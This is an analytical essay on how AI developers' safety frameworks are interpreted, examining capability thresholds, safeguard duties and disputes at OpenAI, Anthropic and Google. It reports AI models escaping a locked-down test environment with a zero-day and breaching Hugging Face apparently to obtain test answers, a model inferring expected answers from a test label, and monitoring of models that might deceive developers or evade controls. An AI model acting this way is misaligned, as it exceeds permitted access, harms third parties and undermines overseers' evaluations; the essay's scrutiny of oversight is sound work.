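Much of the material for the duty reading comes from Hart. In *Discretion*, a paper he gave at Harvard in 1956 that was published in 2013, he asked what discretion is, why legal systems tolerate it, and how to get the most benefit from it with the least harm. According to Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart answered that discretion is a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, halfway between choosing arbitrarily and applying a fixed rule. Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, likewise describes it as rational and partly constrained by law. On this view, an official who tosses a coin has failed to exercise discretion, even if the coin picks an acceptable option.

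The legal duty to take reasonable care has this structure. Hart describes the standard as meant to secure precautions that prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else. A driver should normally stop, look and listen where there may be traffic, but the balance changes if a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Nobody can tell drivers in advance what care will require in every situation, but they still cannot defend a bad decision by pointing out that the law left it to them. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk similarly requires a developer to weigh the harm that safeguards prevent against the burden of adding more.

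The duty can require the developer to reach the right answer or, less strictly, only to judge carefully. If the sergeant studies every service record and still picks the wrong five men, he has failed the first duty but met the second. The duty to judge carefully is easier to apply to severe AI risks, because the right answer may never become known. If a model causes no disaster, its safeguards may have been sufficient, or nobody capable of causing one may have tried. But a reviewer can still check whether the developer considered the relevant questions and whether its evidence supports its conclusion.

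This version also allows for more than one right answer. Hart denied that there was a single right answer when an authority sets fair rates, since it can only find a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. Some answers can still be better than others. For example, several different sets of safeguards might be sufficient for the same model, while many others are not.

Whether a reviewer can fairly criticise a developer's reasoning depends on the wording of the developer's commitment. The developer can object that it promised good safeguards, not good reasoning, and that the reviewer is adding a commitment. This objection is reasonable if it promised only "safeguards of our choosing", which sets no standard. But if it promised "sufficient" safeguards, it cannot know that it has met that standard without judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. A developer that signs the release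 without considering this is ignoring the standard it set.

Another objection is that a developer that writes its own framework both issues the rules and is subject to them, so it is unclear why outsiders should hold it to those rules. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), von Wright separates the agent who issues a command from the agent who receives it. He thought that people can command themselves only "in an analogical or secondary sense". If I order myself to go running every morning, I can cancel the order when it rains, and it is hard to see why anyone else should complain.

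The reply is that a published framework is more like a promise than a private resolution. Developers made commitments to governments at the AI Seoul Summit, and other people may now rely on the frameworks. Promises can also leave room for judgment. In Hart's example, someone promises to visit a friend but then has to look after a person who is dangerously ill. The illness justifies missing the visit, but it doesn't mean there was never a promise. The person who promised has to decide whether the illness is serious enough, and the friend can fairly complain if it was only a cold.

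The comparison with promises is limited because developers can revise their frameworks on their own, whereas people usually have to ask the person they made a promise to before changing it. A duty to judge well under a voluntary clause therefore lasts only as long as the developer keeps the clause, unless a statute makes the clause binding.

### Three clauses under the test

Von Wright's analysis also helps to show which part of a clause is open. He lists several components of a norm, including its character (whether something ought to, may or must not be done), its condition of application (when the norm applies) and its content (what the subject is to do). Three clauses from safety frameworks leave open the character, the condition of application and the content, respectively.

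The first is an optional clause, under which the developer "may also solicit external expert input". The developer complies whether or not it ever consults an outside expert. No conduct could breach the clause, so it fails the test, and the no-requirement reading is correct.

A clause that permits a developer to consult experts could still have a function. Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, disputed von Wright's claim that permission is more than the negation of obligation, and he regarded permissive legal rules as exceptions to some prohibition. For example, if another policy banned staff from sharing unreleased test results outside the company, the permission to consult experts might lift that ban, but it would not oblige anyone to consult them. A reviewer can report that the framework does not require consultation. Whether the developer consulted experts is also worth reporting, but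 as a fact about its practice, not as evidence of compliance.

The second clause is a vague threshold. In 2025 Google DeepMind used the phrase "substantially accelerating" in its threshold for models that speed up AI development. A threshold imposes no duty by itself. It is the condition in what von Wright calls a hypothetical norm, like "if it starts raining" in an order to shut the window if it starts raining. We can therefore apply the breach test only after combining the threshold with a duty that depends on it, such as a duty to strengthen security. If a model made AI research four times faster and the developer did nothing, on the grounds that the speedup was not substantial, the developer would breach that duty. The combined clause therefore has content, and a reviewer can check the measured acceleration against the plain cases.

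The limits on the developer's judgment widened when the company dropped its example of a doubling. A developer that measured a doubling could hardly have denied that the threshold applied while the example was there, but now even that is open to argument. Whether an acceleration of 60% meets the threshold is unclear under either version. The developer may classify it however it likes on the limits reading, but on the duty reading it needs a reason connected with the danger, such as whether research is now moving too fast for the company to test each new model properly. The cost of delaying a launch would not count, because it doesn't affect whether research has accelerated.

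A small difference in wording can determine whether a developer has breached a duty. If the duty begins "when progress substantially accelerates", the facts trigger it. If it begins "when we determine that progress has substantially accelerated", a developer that never makes that determination cannot breach it, unless another clause requires the developer to investigate. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing a risk analysis is worded in the second way.

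The third clause is OpenAI's standard for safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its content is open, since OpenAI has to reduce the risk but the clause does not fix by how much. Releasing a High-level model with no safeguards, or with a filter that failed half the time in the company's own tests, would be a breach that a reviewer could check for. The duty reading also fits this clause well, because the safeguards have to be sufficient to avoid severe harm. The reviewer can therefore examine whether OpenAI's reasons support its conclusion that they achieve that aim.

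OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". This could mean that leadership makes the final judgment about whether the remaining risk is small enough, which is final discretion. It could also mean that leadership may accept any risk it chooses, which is strong discretion, and the sufficiency standard would then constrain it very little. The first interpretation is more reasonable because it gives both clauses an effect, but the quoted words are consistent with either.

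### One release, three findings

The choice of reading affects what a reviewer can report. Suppose a developer with a sufficiency clause releases a model that has reached the relevant threshold. In its tests, hired attackers got past the filters in three of a thousand attempts. The approval record is one line stating that the safeguards are sufficient.

| Reading | What the reviewer examines | Finding |
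|---|---|---|
| No requirement | The wording of the clause | The framework does not require any particular level of protection |
| Limits | The safeguards and their test results | The safeguards are not plainly inadequate, so there is no breach |
| Duty | The developer's reasons as well as the results | The record does not show that anyone considered how many attackers to expect or how much harm one success could do |

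The third finding does not establish a breach, because the staff may have discussed these questions carefully without recording the discussion. The reviewer would need to interview them or see other documents to find out, which a reviewer using the limits reading would have no reason to do.

Summary scores can hide the difference between required and optional commitments. Suppose a framework has ten commitments, four of them optional, and a reviewer reports that the developer complied with all ten. The developer could not have breached the four optional commitments, so it would be more informative to report that it complied with the other six and list those four as containing no requirement.

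A reviewer sometimes has to divide a single clause in the same way. OpenAI is permitted to adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor, but it doesn't have to. If it does adjust them, it must meet the conditions attached to that permission.

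## How developers decide that a capability threshold has been reached

The duties attached to a capability threshold apply only once someone finds that a model has reached it. Developers cannot observe this directly, because doing so would mean, for example, letting a novice try to build a biological weapon with the model's help. Instead, they decide through a series of smaller judgments, and the wording of the threshold settles few of them.

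### From a threat scenario to a warning score

The developer first chooses a threat scenario, an account of who might do harm and how. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released that September, describes a novice pursuing a known pathogen at the High level for biology and an expert pursuing a novel one at the Critical level. The choice affects what to test, because a novice may need to know why a laboratory step failed, while an expert may need help designing something new. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to identify the main bottlenecks and the tests that would track them.

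The developer then picks proxy tests, which measure a safer skill related to the dangerous one. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI tested Astra on predicting the results of real experiments.

| What the model had to predict | Warning score | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
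| How readily bat coronaviruses enter cells with receptors from various mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

OpenAI calls the warning scores "indicative thresholds". It set the last three after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes them as preliminary and difficult to set. A modest change in one of these thresholds could change the result. On the gene-therapy test, Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol both scored about 0.53, so both would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5.

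The meaning of a score depends on whether the proxy is easier or harder than the real task. If the proxy is easier, failing it is evidence that the model can't do the real task. OpenAI makes this argument about the human protein test, because predicting the effects of known mutations is a more constrained problem than designing something new. Passing an easier test, however, is only weak evidence that the model can do the real task. Once models improve enough to pass the easy tests, the developer can no longer show that they lack a dangerous ability, although it may not yet have good evidence that they have it.

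Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to biology. OpenAI retired a test on protein binding after finding that some interim versions of the model had inferred the expected number of correct answers from a label in the test environment. Even a sound test may understate what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

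### Expert opinion, sign-off and verdict

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can cross a warning score without being found to have reached the capability threshold, because the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Staff send the scores, with their comments, to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can then decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

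If the scores stay below the warning levels, the group "may conclude" that the model has not reached the threshold. The framework has no matching rule for scores above those levels, so the group can decide that a test with a high score was too easy. That may well be true, but this discretion means that warning levels fixed in advance restrain the group less than they appear to.

The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. Executives make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the people who approve a judgment about a model's danger work for the company that wants to release it.

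Developers report one of three results: the model has reached the threshold, it has not, or they cannot rule out that it has. OpenAI's framework does not list the third among the Safety Advisory Group's options, but it does commit OpenAI to act before finding that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and it requires additional safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach the Critical level.

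### The precautionary verdict

OpenAI first made a precautionary classification at release in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software on a user's behalf. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its test for the High level, but it treated the system as High and switched on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already explained in June 2025, as its models approached the biology threshold, how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding its tests. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

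The reasoning is that people may die if a developer mistakes a dangerous model for a harmless one, whereas the opposite mistake means spending money on unnecessary filters and inconveniencing some biologists. So it makes sense to act before the evidence is conclusive. Doing so also avoids a long argument about what "meaningful" assistance is.

But "cannot rule out" is also vague. Taken literally, it applies to almost every model, since no set of tests can exclude every possible misuse. The developer must therefore have some level of doubt in mind at which it starts taking precautions. One company might act on a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and another on a 2% chance. A precautionary decision is also hard to prove wrong, because "We are treating this model as High" describes what the company is doing and would still be true if the model turned out to be weaker than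 feared. Outsiders therefore learn little about where the developer thinks the threshold lies.

Precaution was fairly easy at the High level of OpenAI's framework, where the main consequence is that safeguards must be ready before release. At the Critical level, the framework calls for a halt to development.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold

Under the framework's April 2025 text, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools but working without human help, can develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets"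 when given only a high-level goal.

Once a model meets either condition, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". As worded, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the standards, which might be before it has met them. The separate requirement for safeguards during development covers much of that gap.

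In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, used a zero-day flaw to escape a locked-down test environment and reach the internet. They then breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Several critics thought this met the definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the Critical criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards in place before going any further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" would put the models over the threshold, because they had worked alone for a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained several zero-day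 exploits together.

Johnson also acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree. The exploits might not have covered "all severity levels", and a model might have to show that it could take over the core of an operating system. One successful attack is also weak evidence of an ability to break into "many" critical systems.

These doubts apply only to the first condition. The critics' case is stronger under the second, which does not require many targets or every level of severity. The models carried out an attack from beginning to end. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than the clause describes. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target or that the strategy was not "novel". The framework does not define either word in the threshold, but it does mention novel zero-days and novel ways of controlling compromised machines as examples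 of novel operations, which helps the critics somewhat.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August the company said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. This answered Calvin's question for one of the two models, but OpenAI gave no reasons. In September it announced that Astra was the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that the unreleased model from July had never received that label. In its three posts about Astra's risk level in August and September, OpenAI did not apply the two conditions to the July attack.

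### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. In early August, the company's tests of Astra showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. After consulting experts, it reached the preliminary conclusion that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical and was continuing its evaluations.

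OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued, as did Astra training that met the new rules.

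On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It cited several kinds of evidence, which the system card described in more detail two days later. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws while completing it.

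The expert-led assessments matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to offer it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser, but the specialists then realised that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

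Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to place its model below the threshold could have relied on this result, since both conditions refer to hardened systems. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' findings and reached the more cautious verdict.

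OpenAI's summary of the finding is looser than the definition. The company said that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters much the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The summary follows the first condition but omits "all severity levels", the phrase that had made Johnson hesitate in July. OpenAI includes the full definition alongside the summary but does not explain how Astra met that part of it. If the company did not require proof for every level of severity, Johnson's main reason for doubting that the July models were Critical is weaker. The evidence still differs, since OpenAI had tested Astra against several hardened targets, while the July attack was a single uncontrolled event.

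The halt clause also never stopped any work on its own, because OpenAI never publicly declared a model Critical before finding its safeguards sufficient. In the same post, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and stated that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier.

The threshold had some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and accepted large costs while it was still uncertain whether the threshold had been reached, which is arguably better than waiting for certainty and then stopping. But the company chose which work to pause during those weeks, whereas the halt clause covers "further development" without exceptions. To check whether OpenAI had delayed its finding, a reviewer would need the dates on which the main test results arrived and the records of how the Safety Advisory Group interpreted them.

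In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was only beginning that update on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated back to 2023. The September finding used the old definition, and OpenAI was still using the same risk levels in November.

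### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has also had trouble ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This precaution was similar to the one OpenAI took with ChatGPT agent, but Anthropic still held that its model had not reached the threshold.

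Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy, and it has since revised the threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions is met. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that much of this doubling comes from automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

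Anthropic has to make several choices before it can apply the 2x threshold. The policy does not name an index of overall capabilities, so the company has to choose one. It also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without significant help from AI, which gets harder the longer researchers have used AI. Finally, it has to separate the effect of automation from that of a larger budget, though it only needs to find the connection between automation and faster progress "plausible".

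The text also does not specify how long the doubling must last. On a strict reading, one unusually good model might count, though it would not if the line requires a sustained 2x. The sustained reading is natural because one of the two comparisons is with the fastest "extended progress" Anthropic has seen, which a footnote defines as progress over at least three model generations. But that definition describes the earlier period used for comparison.

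### One speed-up, several answers

The speed-up a company finds from AI depends on whether it measures individual tasks or the whole project. Suppose a research team does its tasks one after another, and AI makes 60% of the work five times faster while the other 40% takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52 years, so the team works 1/0.52 ≈ 1.92 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

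At 1.92x, the team is just below a 2x threshold. If AI sped up 65% of the work instead, the result would be 1/(0.35 + 0.13) = 2.08, just above it. The team would reach 2x at a share of 62.5%, and few companies could measure that share precisely enough to be sure which side of the threshold they were on. Raising the speed-up factor from five to six, with the share still at 60%, would also bring the team to exactly 2x.

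Counting only the output of the accelerated tasks would give a very different answer. If those tasks were all programming, the team would produce code about five times as fast, which would look like a dramatic acceleration. But much of the code would sit unused until people decided which experiments to run or until the experiments finished.

Anthropic's threshold does not quite refer to either number, because the company has ruled out interpreting it in terms of researchers' productivity. Anthropic cautions in its policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress. In its example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

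In this example, a team working twice as fast would improve its algorithms ninefold in a year, assuming, generously, that algorithms improve in step with the speed of research. Computing power would still grow threefold, so the total gain would be 3 × 9 = 27. At the normal rate, that gain would take a year and a half, so doubling the speed of research makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

| What the company measures | AI speeds up 60% of the work | AI speeds up 65% of the work |
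|---|---|---|
| Output of the accelerated tasks | 5x | 5x |
| Speed of the research as a whole | 1.92x | 2.08x |
| Rate of progress, with normal growth in computing power | 1.46x | 1.54x |

On the last measure, research would have to run three times as fast to reach the 2x threshold, so AI would have to speed up about 83% of the work. The same team could therefore be far above the threshold, almost exactly at it or well below it, depending on the measure. Anthropic's policy rules out the first measure, and under it the second is at best a proxy for the third. But the third depends on assumptions about computing power and algorithms that the policy gives only as an illustration.

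How a company collects its data can matter as much as which measure it uses. The 60% in this example is the accelerated tasks' share of the work before AI. With the tools in use, a year's work takes 0.52 years, of which those tasks take up 0.12, or 23% of the team's time. If the company asked its staff how much of their time now goes on those tasks and put 23% into the formula, it would calculate a speed-up of 1.23x for a team that is working 1.92 times as fast.

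Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not observed. A team that accepts research speed as a proxy for progress might measure a speedup of 1.92x and expect its next model to raise the accelerated share from 60% to 65%. That team could conclude that the threshold has been met. Another team with the same figures could wait for the next model and measure again.

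## How developers decide when a safeguard requirement applies and what satisfies it

After a developer decides which threshold its model has reached, it still has to decide which safeguard duties apply and whether its safeguards meet them. A developer accused of breaking its framework can therefore argue either that a duty never applied or that it did enough to meet it. Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 were mainly about whether a duty applied, while a fourth, over the security of Anthropic's models, was about whether the company had done enough.

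### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The dispute was about what OpenAI then had to do before its staff used the model widely.

When OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment depends on one row of a table. The last column lists safeguards for the High level, including to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards should stop a model that deceives its developers or works around their controls. The entry does not mention autonomy, but the neighbouring column describes the risk from models that can get past sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Elsewhere, the framework defines this capability as carrying out a long series of actions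 without human direction, enough to bring about a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

If the risk column only explains why OpenAI is concerned, the safeguards are required for any model that is rated High in cybersecurity and is in large-scale internal use. If the column's mention of autonomy is a condition of the requirement, they are required only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

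OpenAI was already using the model internally. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had begun monitoring its internally deployed models five months earlier, and the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. But it was asynchronous, so it could flag an action but not block it beforehand. OpenAI conceded that this was not adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it explains how its safeguards address a risk, so if the requirement applied, the monitoring did not satisfy it.

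OpenAI held that the duty did not apply. In a note in the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability. It said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

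The Midas Project disagreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The watchdog said the High rating required safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have, which would also breach a Californian law that holds developers to their published frameworks. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

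The text gives OpenAI some support. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which could mean that a safeguard applies only where the matching risk exists, and the risk in question involves autonomy. But the framework introduces the table as a list of safeguards for thresholds, and the High cybersecurity threshold does not mention autonomy.

The rest of the document supports the critics' reading. In a second table, the "potential response" to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report for a model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add very little to this response. On the critics' reading, both provisions have a purpose, because a High cybersecurity rating triggers misalignment safeguards by itself and long-range autonomy extends the requirement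 to models that are High in biology or AI self-improvement.

The framework's appendix has a similar problem. It lists claims that can show misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If only highly autonomous models needed the safeguards, the developer could never use this claim for a model that needed them.

Still, the ambiguity was visible ten months before OpenAI announced in February that it had noticed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards as something a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" require. A footnote added that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and called the point unclear. Because the commentary was critical of OpenAI, its uncertainty is good evidence that the wording was open to both readings.

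### How OpenAI assessed autonomy

Under OpenAI's interpretation, whether the safeguard requirement applied depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

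Other results in the system card are mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. In some of Irregular's other tests, it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

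OpenAI could reasonably have concluded from this that the model fell short of long-range autonomy, a demanding standard. But it had taken precautions on cybersecurity without definitive evidence, whereas on autonomy it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the capability, and the safeguards were not required. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have had to ask whether its proxies could rule the capability out. The Midas Project argued that they could not, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

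On the critics' reading, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards were sufficient, which its own reading did not require. It could have argued that they were sufficient because the model lacked autonomy. The framework suggests supporting that argument with evaluations of long-range autonomy, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to find the whole case good enough.

No authority has publicly settled the dispute. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Midas Project's founder renewed the argument, telling Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". The same month, OpenAI described problems with another internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use,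 staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. It presented this as a lesson from the Hugging Face incident, not as a requirement of the disputed clause. The change brought its practice closer to what the critics wanted, but it did not settle what the framework had required in February.

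### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's case was about a duty to publish. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* quotes version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which contained two rules for models that arrive between Risk Reports. Under the public-deployment rule, when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it publishes a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. Under the 30-day rule, it publishes the same kind of discussion within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model is "in scope", meaning that the model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

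The LessWrong forum post reconstructs this timeline for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered to selected organisations for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic deploys the model internally |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Some launch partners, a group that includes Apple, Google and Microsoft, start using it |
| 25 March | The earliest deadline the 30-day rule could have set, counting 24 February as the first day |
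| 2 April | Anthropic publishes version 3.1 of the policy |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, says it has extended access to over 40 more organisations, and publishes its risk discussion |

Anthropic had therefore used the model for six weeks before it published the discussion. It did not say which rule, if any, applied during that time, and no comment under the post is identified as the company's answer. Readers have to infer its interpretation from the documents it published on 7 April.

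In the system card, Anthropic cited the rule for a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, and said that Mythos met this description. The critic took this to mean that Anthropic regarded the April release as a public deployment. If giving access to 40 selected organisations counts as public deployment, then giving it to a dozen of the world's largest technology companies and their peers a few weeks earlier seems to count too. The critic therefore considered the earlier release a probable breach.

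One person replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the general public can use the model, and only the selected organisations could. On this view, the rule did not apply even in April. The passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier card, or from a time when Anthropic planned a wider release. Other commenters found this too generous. One complained that Anthropic tends to imply a commitment and then, when held to it, retreat to what it technically promised.

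Under the general-public reading, Anthropic complied with its policy, but the policy has a gap. Version 3.0 had no category for a model like Mythos, which some outside partners could use but the general public could not. The critic suggested treating any deployment outside Anthropic as public. That rule would be easy to apply, but it would treat giving access to one outside tester the same as a worldwide launch. The system card makes the policy's scope even less clear because it paraphrases the rule as applying when "we release a model", omitting "publicly". If the rule covers any release, it also covers the weeks of partner access.

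### When the 30 days begin

The critic was much less sure about the 30-day rule. Anthropic reported that the risk from misaligned behaviour was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It judged that Mythos had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Neither statement directly establishes whether the new risks were "significant".

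If the chance of a catastrophe rises from one in a million to three in a million, the risk has tripled, which is a significant increase in relative terms, but the absolute increase is tiny. The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6, another of Anthropic's models, to analyse the policy, and its output supported the relative reading. According to that output, the clause is about how far a model's risk exceeds that of existing models, so a low overall risk does not determine whether the increase is significant. The critic replied that "significant" could still refer to the absolute size of the increase.

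They also differed on whether Anthropic was using Mythos for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The company said it used Mythos widely internally, including in research and "as an autonomous agent", sometimes without frequent human interaction. That use comes close to the phrase, but a company could use a model as an agent in many small tasks without handing over whole research projects. The critic guessed that Anthropic would not accept the phrase as a description of its use.

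Even if Mythos was in scope from the start, Anthropic might not have been late. Version 3.0, like the current policy, gave Anthropic 30 days to publish from its own determination that a model was in scope, and it set no deadline for that determination. By the critic's count, a determination on or before 8 March would have required publication before 7 April. So if Anthropic complied, it either found that Mythos was not in scope or did not decide until 9 March or later. According to a passage that the Claude analysis quotes, Anthropic admitted that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally. The clause gives a company more time to publish if it does not yet know how risky its model is, which seems backwards. The critic proposed requiring the determination before internal deployment begins.

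Version 3.1 changed the comparison but left this problem unsolved. An internal model was now in scope if it posed significant risks "beyond those posed by models that are covered by a prior Risk Report", rather than beyond those of Anthropic's public models. The post suggests that this might have excluded Mythos because there was no earlier report to compare it with. That seems mistaken, since the system card the post quotes refers to a Risk Report covering Claude Opus 4.6. The change also came too late to affect a deadline of 25 March.

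### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's dispute began with promises it had made to governments. In voluntary commitments the White House announced in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports on all significant new public releases of their most powerful models, including safety evaluation results. At the Seoul summit in 2024, they promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to be open about how they did so.

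Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and within days anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the first release, and a fuller account of its safety testing in late April.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before general availability. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and intended to publish the card when the model became generally available.

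In August, about 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

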